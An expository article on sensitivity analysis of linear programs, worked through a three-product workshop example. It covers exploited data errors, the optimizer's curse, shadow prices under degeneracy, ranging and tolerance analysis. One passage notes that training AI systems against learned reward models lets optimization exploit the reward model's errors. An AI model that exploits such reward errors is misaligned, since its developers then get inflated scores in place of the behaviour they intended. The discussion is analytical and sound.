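# Sensitivity and postoptimality analysis of solutions that depend on fragile data

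## How an optimal plan can rest on a few wrong numbers

Sensitivity analysis, or postoptimality analysis, is the study of how the solution of an optimization model changes when its data change. It is part of operations research, which applies mathematics to decisions in areas such as production, transport and staffing. An analyst models the decision as a quantity to maximize within a set of limits, and a computer finds the best plan. Sensitivity analysis starts from that plan and measures how much it depends on the model's data.

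Sensitivity analysis is needed because the numbers in a model may be wrong. Jensen and Bard, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, observe that analysts rarely know most of a model's coefficients with certainty and have to estimate them from historical or empirical data. The resulting plan, called the nominal solution, is optimal if every number in the model is exactly right. If some numbers are wrong, it may still be a good plan, or it may be one that nobody would have chosen had they known the correct numbers.

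### The parts of a linear program

Most of the classical theory concerns the linear program (LP), a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear objective subject to linear constraints. "Linear" means that each activity contributes in proportion to its amount and that the contributions of different activities add up. For example, doubling the output doubles both the profit and the hours required.

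The example is a small workshop that makes three products, A, B and C, and has 24 machine hours and 6 labour hours available.

| | A | B | C | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine hours per unit | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Labour hours per unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| True profit per unit | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | |
| Profit on record per unit | 5 | 4 | 4 | |

If we set aside the last row for now, the problem with the true profits is to maximize 5A + 4B + 2.5C, subject to 6A + 4B + 3C ≤ 24 and A + 2B + C ≤ 6. The quantities can be fractional but not negative.

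The model uses three kinds of data. The objective coefficients are the profits per unit (5, 4 and 2.5), the right-hand sides are the amounts available (24 and 6), and the constraint coefficients are the six figures for hours per unit. Jensen and Bard consider the constraint coefficients usually the most trustworthy, because they tend to describe a physical relation between an activity and a resource, whereas costs and demands change with the market.

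### Why the best plan lies at a corner

All the plans that respect the limits make up the feasible region. The workshop has three quantities to choose, so its feasible region is a solid with flat faces. The plans that earn some fixed profit, say 15, lie on a plane that cuts through the solid. As the profit rises, the plane moves outward, parallel to itself. The last part of the solid it touches is a corner, an edge or a face, and edges and faces also contain corners.

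*Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of university lecture notes, proves without a picture that if an optimal plan exists, there is one at a corner. Suppose an optimal plan is not at a corner. Then it lies on a straight line between two other feasible plans. Profit is linear, so the plan's profit is a weighted average of the profits at the two ends. Neither end can earn more than the optimum, so both must earn exactly the same. One can therefore move along the line without changing the profit until some positive quantity reaches zero. Repeating this step removes positive quantities one at a time, so the process must stop at a corner.

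The corners can also be found by algebra. Adding a slack variable, the amount of a resource that stays idle, turns each limit into an equation. The workshop then has two equations in five unknowns (A, B, C, idle machine hours, idle labour hours), and setting any three unknowns to zero fixes the other two. Those two are the basis. In general, the basis is the set of variables, slacks included, that the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, solves for at a corner while holding the others at zero. Of the ten possible pairs, four are ruled out because they give a negative quantity (the basis of B and C, for instance, would require making −3 of B). Here are the remaining six.

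| Basis | A | B | C | Idle machine hours | Idle labour hours | Profit, correct data | Profit, C recorded at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, machine slack | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| C, machine slack | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 24 |
| A, labour slack | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | **26** |
| A and B | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **21** | 21 |

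With correct data, the workshop should make 3 of A and 1.5 of B, which earns 21. Nobody solves large problems by listing every corner, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The simplex method searches the corners more selectively.

Because the optimum sits at a corner, the plan stays the same as the data shift, then changes abruptly. The plan with A and C earns 10 plus four times whatever C is worth, so it overtakes the plan with A and B when C is worth more than 2.75. If C is worth 2.74, the workshop should make none of it, but at 2.76 it should make 4 of C and stop making B, for an extra 0.04 in profit. Brown and Rosenthal (2008), drawing on decades of consulting practice, write in *Optimization Tradecraft* that optimization has a "well-earned reputation" for turning small changes in inputs into very large changes in advice.

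### One wrong profit figure

Now suppose the recorded profit for C is 4, but C actually earns 2.5, and all the other data are correct. In the last column of the table, the best corner is 2 of A and 4 of C, with a calculated profit of 26. The workshop can carry out this plan, which uses exactly 24 machine hours and 6 labour hours, but the plan actually earns 20. The workshop could have earned the same 20 by making 4 of A and leaving two labour hours idle.

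The shortfall against the model's figure is easy to confuse with the loss against the best available plan. The shortfall is 6, from an error of 1.5 on each of 4 units, while the loss is only 1. A manager can see the shortfall by comparing the accounts with the forecast, but finding the loss requires correcting the record and solving the problem again.

The figure for C is an exploited model error, an error that makes a plan look better than it is and so leads the optimizer to choose it. The optimizer only compares totals, so it cannot distinguish a profit that is high because the product is good from one that is high because somebody typed it in wrongly. Brown and Rosenthal warn that a solver gives its user no sign that its analysis rests on bogus data.

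Both halves of the definition are needed. Suppose the record instead overstated A at 5.5 and had C right. The plan with A and B would have a calculated value of 22.5, still higher than every other corner. The forecast would be 1.5 too high, but the workshop would still make what it should. The error would inflate the plan's value without causing the choice. Overstating C at 2.7 would have even less effect, because C stays out of the plan at any value below 2.75.

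If the record undervalued C, at 1 or even zero, the plan would remain 3 of A and 1.5 of B, and it would earn the predicted 21. Jensen and Bard give the general rule that reducing the objective coefficient of a variable outside the basis cannot make that variable more attractive, so the coefficient can fall by any amount without changing the plan. Undervaluing an activity is therefore harmless if the correct plan already leaves it out, but it can do harm if the activity belongs in the plan. If the record put B at 3 instead of 4, the plan with A and B would appear to earn 19.5, and the workshop would choose a plan that earns 20, which is 1 less than it could have earned. Because the chosen plan would earn the predicted 20, no one would have a reason to look for the mistake.

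So the optimizer leaves out activities that look worse than they are and selects those that look better than they are. Errors that make an activity look better therefore accumulate in the plan that people carry out. These errors can occur in any of the three kinds of data. For example, if C's profit is correctly recorded as 2.5 but its machine time is recorded as 2 hours instead of 3, the best plan on paper is 3 of A and 3 of C, with a value of 22.5. That plan would actually need 27 machine hours, but the workshop has only 24.

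The same problem occurs in finance, where mean-variance optimization picks a portfolio by weighing expected return against risk. Michaud (1989) wrote in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions. Without constraints, he wrote, it can do worse than investing equal amounts in every asset.

### The optimizer's curse

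The error in C is invented for illustration. Real data contain many errors, with some values too high and others too low. These errors tend to cancel in the estimated value of a plan fixed in advance, but not in that of a plan chosen because its estimate was the highest.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The optimizer's curse is the expected shortfall of the chosen option's true value below its estimate, which arises because the highest estimate was chosen. It does not require careless estimates. Let each option i have a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ that is unbiased, so that Vᵢ equals μᵢ on average. Write "chosen" for the option with the highest estimate and "best" for the option with the highest true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the best option, and its true value is at most as high. Therefore

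V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is best, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) gives the proof in this form in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*.

If ten options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same spread, we can calculate how far the highest estimate will exceed the true value on average. Measured in standard deviations from the true value, the highest estimate is below a number v only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(v)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of the highest estimate is therefore the integral of v · 10φ(v)Φ(v)⁹ over all v, where φ is the normal density, or about 1.54. So if ten projects are each worth 100 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10,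 the highest estimate will average about 115.4. The average excess is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, and it keeps growing at a diminishing rate as the number of options increases.

In this example the choice itself does no harm, since all ten projects are equally good. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, makes the point generally: the fault lies in taking the winning estimate at face value, and choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision. (In the workshop both things went wrong.)

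The curse is worst when the options' true values are equal. When they differ, the best option is chosen more often, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, but an error in their simulation made the curse appear to fade much too quickly as that distance grew. Their 2007 correction raised the expected shortfall for options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. In that case, the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The shortfall nearly vanishes only when the options are about three standard deviations apart.

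Correlation between the errors also weakens the effect, which matters for linear programs because their corners share data. If the profit of A is too high, every plan that contains A looks better, and the ranking of those plans changes less than the size of the error suggests. An overestimate for C makes only the plans that contain C look better. We therefore can't estimate the optimism of a linear program by counting its corners and applying the calculation for independent options. The bias still has the same direction, however, and the calculation suggests checking figures that favour one activity over its rivals.

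Smith and Winkler recommend blending each estimate with a prior judgment of what such an option is usually worth. A manager who knows that products like C tend to earn between 2 and 3 would lower a recorded 4 before planning. Choosing by the blended values removes the winner's curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that systematic error in a fitted model can have the same effect as random noise. In one simulation, the reported gains were around 60% although no gain was possible.

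### What analysts compute after solving

An analyst can check how a solution responds to different data. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a lecture from a course on mathematical programming, covers changes in the objective coefficients, right-hand sides and constraint coefficients, and the addition of a new activity or constraint. Routine practice is narrower, and the standard report shows how much each objective coefficient and each right-hand side can change before the basis stops being optimal, as explained in *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program*, written for users of the JuMP modelling software. Vanderbei (2014), in *Sensitivity and Parametric Analyses*, similarly defines sensitivity analysis as finding how much the data can change while the division into basic and nonbasic variables stays optimal.

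All these computations start from the recorded numbers. In the workshop, they would start from a profit of 4 for C and a basis of A and C, so the analyst would learn a lot about the effects of small changes around a plan that should not have been chosen. Opinions differ on how useful the computations are. Jensen and Bard repeat the common saying that postoptimality analysis is the most important part of the calculations, while Brown and Rosenthal call the classical version "bunk" and would rather solve the model many times with different inputs.

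The dispute is about whether the available diagnostics reveal an exploited model error to someone who does not already know it is there. We can test this on the workshop. The diagnostics are shadow prices (the value of one more unit of a resource), ranging (how far one number can vary before the basis stops being optimal), parametric analysis (tracing the solution as data move along a path) and scenario testing (trying several complete sets of data).

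A second question is whether the operations researcher's diagnostics have any equivalent for objectives that are learned from data rather than written down by an analyst. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that a learned model of an objective can be highly accurate on its training data and still have errors that optimization systematically exploits. AI developers optimize against learned objectives like this when they train a system to score well with a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgments to rate outputs.

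## Shadow prices and reduced costs

The calculation a solver uses to find the best plan for a linear program also yields a shadow price for each limit and a reduced cost for each activity left out of the plan. A limit's shadow price is the change in the optimal value per unit change in its right-hand side. In the workshop, with correct data, raising machine time from 24 to 25 hours changes the best plan to 3.25 of A and 1.375 of B. This plan earns 21.75 instead of 21, so the shadow price of machine time is 0.75 per hour.

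### The dual problem

Suppose an outsider wants to buy all the workshop's hours and offers y₁ per machine hour and y₂ per labour hour. The workshop should refuse if the hours that go into a unit of some product would fetch less than the product earns. A unit of A takes 6 machine hours and 1 labour hour and earns 5, so an acceptable offer must satisfy 6y₁ + y₂ ≥ 5. B and C impose similar conditions. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible in total, so with correct data the buyer's problem is to

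minimize 24y₁ + 6y₂, subject to 6y₁ + y₂ ≥ 5, 4y₁ + 2y₂ ≥ 4 and 3y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5, with no negative prices.

This is the dual problem, and the workshop's own problem is the primal. An acceptable offer never costs less than a feasible plan earns, because the hours in each product cost at least its profit and the plan uses no more hours than the workshop has. Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky (2004), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear optimization*, call this weak duality. They also describe strong duality, which says that the cheapest offer and the best plan have exactly the same value. The two values are equal only if the hours in every product the workshop makes cost exactly its profit and any resource with hours to spare has a price of zero.

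The correct plan makes A and B, so the first two conditions hold with equality: 6y₁ + y₂ = 5 and 4y₁ + 2y₂ = 4. Solving them gives the shadow prices, 0.75 for a machine hour and 0.5 for a labour hour. The total bill at these prices is 18 + 3 = 21, the same as the workshop's profit. Changing the number of machine hours changes only the objective of the dual, and if the change is small, the same prices still minimize the total bill. The optimal value therefore rises by 0.75 for each extra machine hour.

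With C recorded at 4, the plan makes A and C. The conditions that hold with equality are now 6y₁ + y₂ = 5 and 3y₁ + y₂ = 4, which give 1/3 for a machine hour and 3 for a labour hour. The wrong profit figure makes labour, which was the less valuable resource, appear nine times as valuable as machine time. A manager who trusted these prices would pay up to 3 for an hour of overtime. With 7 labour hours, the plan based on the wrong figure becomes 1 of A and 6 of C, and profit appears to rise by 3. But that plan actually earns 5 + 15 = 20, the same as the flawed plan earned without overtime, so the workshop would lose everything it paid for the extra hour.

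The shadow prices stay at their correct values of 0.75 and 0.5 while the recorded profit of C is below 2.75. Above that, each increase of 1 in the recorded profit raises the price of labour by 2 and lowers the price of machine time by 1/3. The prices change continuously at 2.75, even though the plan jumps there. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026) proves this kind of continuity for models whose costs depend on an uncertain number. One of its examples is the shadow price of a limit on electricity imports from the grid.

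### Reduced costs

The reduced cost of an unused activity is the value of the resources it would consume minus its profit. A unit of C uses 3 machine hours and 1 labour hour, which are worth 3 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.75 at the correct prices. C earns 2.5, so its reduced cost is 0.25.

Gal (1986), in *Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy*, gives two practical readings of this figure. It is what the workshop would lose by making one unit of C anyway: the remaining hours allow 2.75 of A and 1.125 of B, for a total of 20.75. It is also the amount by which C's profit would have to rise before C deserved a place in the plan, which is why the plan changes at 2.75. (Gal's survey also shows that textbooks use "opportunity cost", "imputed cost" and "shadow price" quite loosely, so it pays to check which figure a given report means.)

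The flawed model's plan leaves out product B. The hours B uses appear to be worth 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 3 = 7.33, but B earns only 4, so its reduced cost is 3.33. This suggests that B's profit would have to rise by more than 80% before B was worth making, even though B belongs in the correct plan.

The error also affects decisions about new products. Jensen and Bard explain that an analyst can "price out" a new activity by computing its reduced cost at the current prices, without re-solving the model. Suppose the workshop considers a fourth product that takes 2 machine hours and 2 labour hours and earns 3. At the correct prices those hours are worth 2.5, less than the product earns, so the workshop should make it. At the flawed prices they are worth 6.67, so the analyst would reject a good product because of a mistake in the record for C.

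### How the value responds to each number

Shadow prices give the effect of changing a right-hand side. Similar rates exist for the other two kinds of data. Below, x_j is the amount of activity j in the optimal plan, and y_i is the shadow price of resource i.

| Number that changes | Change in the optimal value per unit |
|---|---|
| Profit of activity j | x_j |
| Amount of resource i available | y_i |
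| Amount of resource i that a unit of activity j uses | −y_i · x_j |

If the profit per unit of A rises by 0.1 and the plan makes 2 units of A, the plan earns 0.2 more. If each unit of C takes a little more labour, a plan that makes 4 units of C needs four times that extra labour, and each extra hour reduces profit by the shadow price of labour.

More formally, let c_j be the profits, b_i the available amounts and a_ij the constraint coefficients, and consider the expression

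L = Σ c_j x_j + Σ y_i (b_i − Σ a_ij x_j).

At the optimum, each resource is either fully used or has a price of zero, so the second sum is zero and L equals the optimal value. Because x and y are optimal, small adjustments to them have no first-order effect on L. We can therefore hold them fixed and differentiate with respect to the number that changes, which gives the three rates in the table. *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (2020) shows that the products y_i · x_j each have a single value if the optimal plan is unique and nondegenerate.

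In the flawed model, the plan is 2 of A, none of B and 4 of C, and the prices are 1/3 and 3. The six constraint coefficients have these rates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine hours per unit | −0.67 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Labour hours per unit | −6 | 0 | **−12** |

The calculated value is most sensitive to the labour per unit of C. If that labour were 1.1 hours instead of 1, a linear estimate puts the fall in value at about 1.2. The exact fall is 1, because the value follows a curve when a constraint coefficient changes. The same 0.1-hour error in the machine time for A would change the value by less than 0.07. An analyst with one afternoon for re-measuring should therefore spend it on the labour for C, and leave the hours for B alone unless there is some other reason to doubt them.

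The ranking depends on how wrong each number is likely to be, so the analyst should multiply each rate by a plausible error in that number. If every number could be 1% off, the labour available would matter most (0.18), followed by the profit of C (0.16) and the labour per unit of C (0.12). If all the numbers were 1% off in the unfavourable direction at once, the calculated value would fall by about 3%. The profits, the available hours and the hours per unit would each contribute 1%, because the sums Σ c_j x_j, Σ b_i y_i and Σ y_i a_ij x_j all equal the optimal value. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) similarly defines the sensitivity of a whole model as the rate at which the worst-case value deteriorates when the data widen into intervals.

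Errors in several coefficients can also have the same cause. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (Derval, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an electricity model in which the efficiency of one device appears in the constraints for every time period. An error in that efficiency affects all those coefficients, and their rates add up. In the workshop, if the labour times for A and C both included the same packing step, an error in the length of that step would have a rate of −18.

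### What the rates leave out

All these rates describe the optimal value after the workshop has adjusted its plan, so they don't apply to a plan already under way. If C takes 1.1 labour hours, the optimal value falls from 26 to 25, and the workshop reaches 25 only by switching to 2.33 of A and 3.33 of C. The original plan would need 6.4 labour hours, and the workshop has 6.

An error can also have a rate of zero and still ruin the plan. Suppose C really does earn 4, but the record gives its labour time as 0.5 hours instead of 1. The best plan on paper is 8 of C, which uses all 24 machine hours and apparently only 4 of the 6 labour hours. Labour seems to be left over, so its shadow price is zero, and so is the rate for C's labour time. In fact the plan needs 8 labour hours. Because the error made labour look plentiful, the one wrong number is at the bottom of the ranking.

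The rate is also zero for numbers that belong to unused activities. If B's recorded value of 3 is too low and keeps B out of the plan, the rates will give no reason to check it.

A high rate does not mean that a number is wrong. Every rate in this section is calculated from the recorded data, so it can measure how much depends on a number but not whether the number is true. Labour per unit of C has the highest rate in the table above, and it is correct. The profit of C is wrong, and its rate is 4, the highest of the three profits. The rates are some help in finding such an error, since a profit figure that brings a product into the plan by being too high always has a positive rate. An analyst who checked the profit of everything in the plan against the accounts, starting with the largest quantity, would find this error immediately. The analyst would use the rates only to decide which profit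 to check first, and would still need the accounts to see that the figure was wrong.

### When a limit has two prices

A resource can have two shadow prices instead of one in a degenerate solution, where several bases describe the same optimal corner. One applies to gaining a unit and the other to losing one.

To see how, take the correct data, leave out C, and add a limit of 4.5 on the total number of units, A + B ≤ 4.5 (perhaps the shelf has no more room). The best plan is still 3 of A and 1.5 of B, and it fills the shelf exactly. The new limit excludes nothing, because the machine and labour limits already prevent the workshop from making more than 4.5 units. Yet it changes what machine time is worth. With 25 machine hours, the workshop would like to make 3.25 of A and 1.375 of B, which no longer fits on the shelf. The best it can do is 3.5 of A and 1 of B, for 21.5, so the extra hour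 is worth only 0.5. With 23 hours the shelf is not in the way, the best plan earns 20.25, and the lost hour costs 0.75. (If the workshop could also make C, the extra hour would be worth 0.7.)

The dual problem now has a third price, y₃, for a place on the shelf. Since the plan contains both products, 6y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 5 and 4y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃ = 4. These two equations don't determine all three prices, but they give y₂ = 2y₁ − 1 and y₃ = 6 − 8y₁. Prices cannot be negative, so y₁ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. Every value in that interval gives an optimal dual solution with a total of 21.

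*Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) explains how to read such a set of solutions. The buying price, or the value of one more unit of a resource, is the smallest price that any optimal dual solution assigns to it. The selling price, or the value lost when one unit is removed, is the largest. This is because the dual minimizes. When the workshop gains an hour, the new optimum is the lowest value that any optimal set of prices puts on the enlarged stock of hours. When it loses an hour, the lowest value comes from the set of prices that deducts the most for that hour.

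| | Gain per extra unit | Loss per unit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hours | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labour hours | 0 | 0.5 |
| Places on the shelf | 0 | 2 |

These are rates for small changes; the loss per place on the shelf, for example, becomes larger after the first half unit.

According to Gal, Strum was probably the first to publish on the problem, with an example in which one more unit of a resource raises the optimal value by 0.5 and one less lowers it by 1.4. Eilon and Flavell then proposed that prices could be "many-sided", since they had found a third basis for the same corner with its own set of prices. Gal rejects this because the third set contains a negative price and so is not an optimal dual solution. Later work confirmed that only the smallest and largest optimal values of a price have an economic meaning. Gal also reports a warning from Aucamp and Steinberg that even a limit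 that excludes nothing, like the one on shelf space, affects the prices of the others. In the workshop, deleting the shelf limit would give a price of 0.75 for an extra machine hour, but the shelf would still restrict how the workshop could use that hour.

### What solvers report

A simplex solver stops at one optimal basis and prints its shadow prices. The workshop with the shelf has two optimal bases, with a shadow price for machine time of 0.75 in one and 0.5 in the other. Interior-point methods can end on a value strictly between the two. All of these are correct solutions of the dual. But if the report shows 0.75 and an hour of machine overtime costs 0.6, a manager will buy an hour that brings in only 0.5.

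Ho demonstrated the same thing with LINDO, a commercial package. In his example, a minimum-cost plan has to meet three requirements. LINDO gave a price of zero for the first requirement, but raising the requirement by 0.1 raised the cost by 1.8, a rate of 18 per unit. The problem could be detected from the printout, which also listed how far each right-hand side can rise or fall before the basis changes. A printed price is right for a change in either direction if the allowable change in that direction is above zero. The allowable increase for the first requirement was zero, so its printed price was not reliable for an increase. Changing the right-hand side slightly and solving again gives the true rate.

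Different packages may stop at different bases, so they can report different ranges for the same model. The documentation of GAMS, a modelling system, includes ranges from two solvers, CPLEX and OSL, for a small transport problem with a degenerate optimum. According to CPLEX, the cost of shipping from Seattle to New York could fall by 0.009 before the basis changed but could not rise. According to OSL, it could rise without limit but could not fall. Each range is correct for the basis that solver found. The two solvers also differed on a model with no degeneracy, because OSL ignored some basis changes as "uninteresting". CPLEX reported that one right-hand side could fall from 12 to 8, while OSL reported that it could fall to 2, even though below 8 the resource becomes scarce and its shadow price becomes positive.

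In *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!*, Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997) reviewed the difficulties with standard software and proposed a framework that can work from bases, optimal values or the optimal partition. The optimal partition sorts the variables by whether they are positive in some optimal plan, so it does not depend on the basis at which a solver stops. They applied all three approaches to a large oil refinery model and found them usable in practice.

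Koltai and Terlaky (2000), in *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results*, explain why correct output still misleads people. Most packages answer a mathematical question about the optimality of a basis, while a manager wants to know about the plan, for instance whether the workshop should keep making the same products, or whether an hour will still be worth the same next month. The answers coincide unless there is degeneracy, in which case they can differ. Koltai and Terlaky warn of considerable financial losses when managers confuse the two.

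Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, write that most commercial solvers still provide only information about the basis, and they had to solve additional linear programs to get the rest. The sensitivity report in JuMP, which its tutorial demonstrates with the open-source solver HiGHS, leaves out constraint coefficients, so users have to calculate the rates for these coefficients by multiplying shadow prices by quantities. In a degenerate model, even those products depend on the basis. On a set of benchmark problems, *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* found that estimates from a single basis were usually close to the true worst-case rate, but in one problem they were wrong by an order of magnitude.

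### Plans in whole units

Everything so far assumes that the workshop can make 1.5 of B. If products come only in whole units, the model is an integer program, and it has no shadow prices of this kind. With correct data and 24 machine hours, the best whole-number plan earns 20 (4 of A is one such plan). With 25 hours, the workshop can make 3 of A, 1 of B and 1 of C, which earns 21.5. Half an extra hour is therefore worth nothing, and the first full hour is worth 1.5. A second extra hour adds nothing more. The optimal value changes in steps, so its rate of change is zero except at the steps, where it does not exist. Strong duality also fails, because the dual problem still gives 21 for 24 hours and no whole-number plan earns that much in that time.

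The GAMS documentation therefore offers no ranging for models with whole-number requirements. The simplest substitute is to change the data and solve again. Another is to ignore the whole-number requirement and use the ordinary shadow prices as a rough guide. In the workshop example, these would be 0.75 for each of the two hours.

Lagrangian relaxation keeps the whole-number requirement but replaces one of the resource limits with a charge for each unit used and a credit for the amount available. Any charge gives an upper bound on what the workshop can earn. For example, if we charge 0.75 per machine hour, we credit the workshop with 24 × 0.75 = 18 for the hours available. After the charge, A, B and C earn 0.5, 1 and 0.25 per unit. The labour limit still applies, and six labour hours can yield at most 3, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 18 + 3 = 21. The bound takes little computation,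 and we can recalculate it for other data.

Derval and colleagues use this method, among others, to bound the optimal value as an uncertain number in the constraints varies over an interval. They point out that solving at many separate values guarantees nothing about the values in between, where the optimal value may behave erratically. Few earlier methods for constraint coefficients work on integer programs. The tightness of their own bounds depended heavily on the problem. The best upper and lower bounds were each off by about 5% for choosing facility sites, but the best lower bound was off by 47.5% for scheduling power plants.

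## Ranging and parametric analysis

A shadow price holds only while the current basis stays optimal. Ranging computes how far one number in the data can change before the basis stops being optimal, and parametric analysis tracks how the optimum changes beyond that point.

### Solving for a range

A basis is optimal if its quantities, shadow prices and reduced costs are all zero or more. A negative quantity would make the plan impossible. A negative shadow price or reduced cost would mean that the workshop could earn more by leaving some hours idle or by making a product it now leaves out. To compute a range, we write these conditions with one number unknown and solve them for that number.

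In the flawed model, the record puts C's profit at 4 and the best plan is 2 of A and 4 of C. Let c stand for that profit. The hours in A and C must cost exactly what each product earns, so 6y₁ + y₂ = 5 and 3y₁ + y₂ = c. A machine hour is then worth (5 − c)/3 and a labour hour 2c − 5. At these prices the reduced cost of B is (8c − 22)/3. We need

- a machine price of zero or more, so c ≤ 5;
- a labour price of zero or more, so c ≥ 2.5;
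- a reduced cost of zero or more for B, so c ≥ 2.75.

The quantities don't depend on c and add no condition, so C's profit can lie anywhere between 2.75 and 5. (The true profit, 2.5, is just outside, but nothing in the calculation tells the analyst so.)

The range for the hours available depends instead on keeping both quantities nonnegative. With m machine hours, the equations 6A + 3C = m and A + C = 6 give A = (m − 18)/3 and C = (36 − m)/3. Neither is negative as long as m is between 18 and 36. The same method gives the rest of the table.

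| Number | Recorded value | Range | At the lower end | At the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of A | 5 | 4 to 8 | A leaves the plan | C leaves the plan |
| Profit of B | 4 | up to 7.33 | no lower limit | B enters the plan |
| Profit of C | 4 | 2.75 to 5 | B replaces C | A leaves the plan |
| Machine hours | 24 | 18 to 36 | A falls to zero | C falls to zero |
| Labour hours | 6 | 4 to 8 | C falls to zero | A falls to zero |

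For larger problems, matrix notation is more convenient. Let the columns of M contain the constraint coefficients of the basic variables, let b be the available amounts, and let p be the profits of the basic variables. The quantities are M⁻¹b and the shadow prices are pM⁻¹. An unused activity with profit c_j and resource use a_j has the reduced cost pM⁻¹a_j − c_j. A change in b affects only the quantities, and a change in a profit affects only the prices and reduced costs. Neither change alters M, so every condition is linear in the changed number, and a solver that has found the basis can compute the ranges with little extra work.

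### What stays fixed inside a range

If C's profit drops from 4 to 3, the workshop should still make 2 of A and 4 of C. The plan's calculated value falls from 26 to 22, and the shadow prices change from 1/3 and 3 to 2/3 and 1. A change in a product's profit within its range therefore leaves the plan the same but can change the plan's value and the shadow prices.

If the workshop has 30 machine hours instead of 24, the basis is still A and C and a machine hour is still worth 1/3, but the best plan changes to 4 of A and 2 of C. Changing a right-hand side within its range changes the plan and its value but not the basis or the prices.

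Within the range for a requirement, the optimal basis stays the same, but the plan itself can change, and the two are easy to confuse. The JuMP tutorial solves a small cost problem in which the right-hand side of one requirement, 6x + 8y ≥ 100, has a range from 96 to about 102.86. It describes the plan, x = 15 and y = 1.25, as staying optimal throughout that range. But if the requirement rises to 102, a manager who keeps this plan will fall short of it, and the best plan is x = 16.5 and y = 0.375.

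When a plan is degenerate, a range describes only one of several bases for that plan, so it may be too narrow or even have zero width.

### Errors in several numbers

Each range is calculated as if all the other numbers were right. If A actually earns 4.4 and C earns 4.5, both values lie inside their ranges, but the plan with A and C earns 26.8, while the workshop could earn 27 by making 6 of C and nothing else.

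The 100 percent rule is a quick check for changes like these. It divides each change by the largest change that the number's range allows in that direction. According to the Encyclopedia of Operations Research's *Hundred Percent Rule* (2013), the current basis stays optimal if these ratios total 100% or less. A's profit may fall by 1, so a fall of 0.6 uses 60% of its allowance. C's may rise by 1, so a rise of 0.5 uses 50%. The total is 110%, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the current basis stays optimal.

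The rule works because the optimality conditions are linear in the profits. If the plan is optimal for two sets of profits, it is also optimal for any weighted average of them. It is optimal at the recorded profits and at the end of each range, where only one profit has changed. Whenever the ratios add up to one or less, the changed profits are a weighted average of these points.

The plan can still be the best one when the total exceeds 100%. Suppose A earns 4.5 and C earns 3.2. A's fall is 50% of its allowance and C's is 64%, for a total of 114%. The plan of 2 of A and 4 of C earns 21.8 at these profits, while the next best corner, with A and B, earns 19.5. The plan stays best because the two changes partly offset each other. A's lower limit of 4 comes from the comparison with C, so it falls when C's profit falls.

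The rule also works for right-hand sides, and an analyst can apply it to the profits and the hours separately because the conditions on the prices do not involve the hours and the conditions on the quantities do not involve the profits. In the workshop, profit changes that use 60% of their allowance and changes in hours that use 60% of theirs would therefore together leave the basis optimal.

### Wendell's tolerance approach

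The 100 percent rule requires an analyst to know which changes to test. Richard Wendell's tolerance approach instead gives one percentage that covers all of them. *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* defines the maximum tolerance as the largest percentage by which the selected numbers can all be wrong, independently of each other, while the same basis remains optimal. If the selected numbers are objective coefficients, the plan also remains the same.

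To compute it for the three profits in the flawed model, we assume each profit is wrong in the worst direction for each condition. The machine price stays nonnegative as long as A earns at least as much as C. If every profit can be wrong by up to a fraction τ, the worst case is A earning 5(1 − τ) and C earning 4(1 + τ). These are equal when τ is 1/9, or 11.1%.

The general formula for this case divides the margin in each condition by the sum of the absolute sizes of its terms. Wendell and Chen (2010) give it in *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis*, a review of thirty years of work on the approach.

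| Condition | Margin | Sum of terms | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine price ≥ 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 11.1% |
| Labour price ≥ 0 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 23.1% |
| Reduced cost of B ≥ 0 (times 3) | 32 − 10 − 12 = 10 | 32 + 10 + 12 = 54 | 18.5% |

The smallest of these, 11.1%, is the tolerance of the plan. If only one profit changes, A's can fall by 20% or rise by 60%, C's can fall by 31% or rise by 25%, and B's can rise by 83%. The tolerance is lower than any of these limits because A's profit can be overstated while C's is understated.

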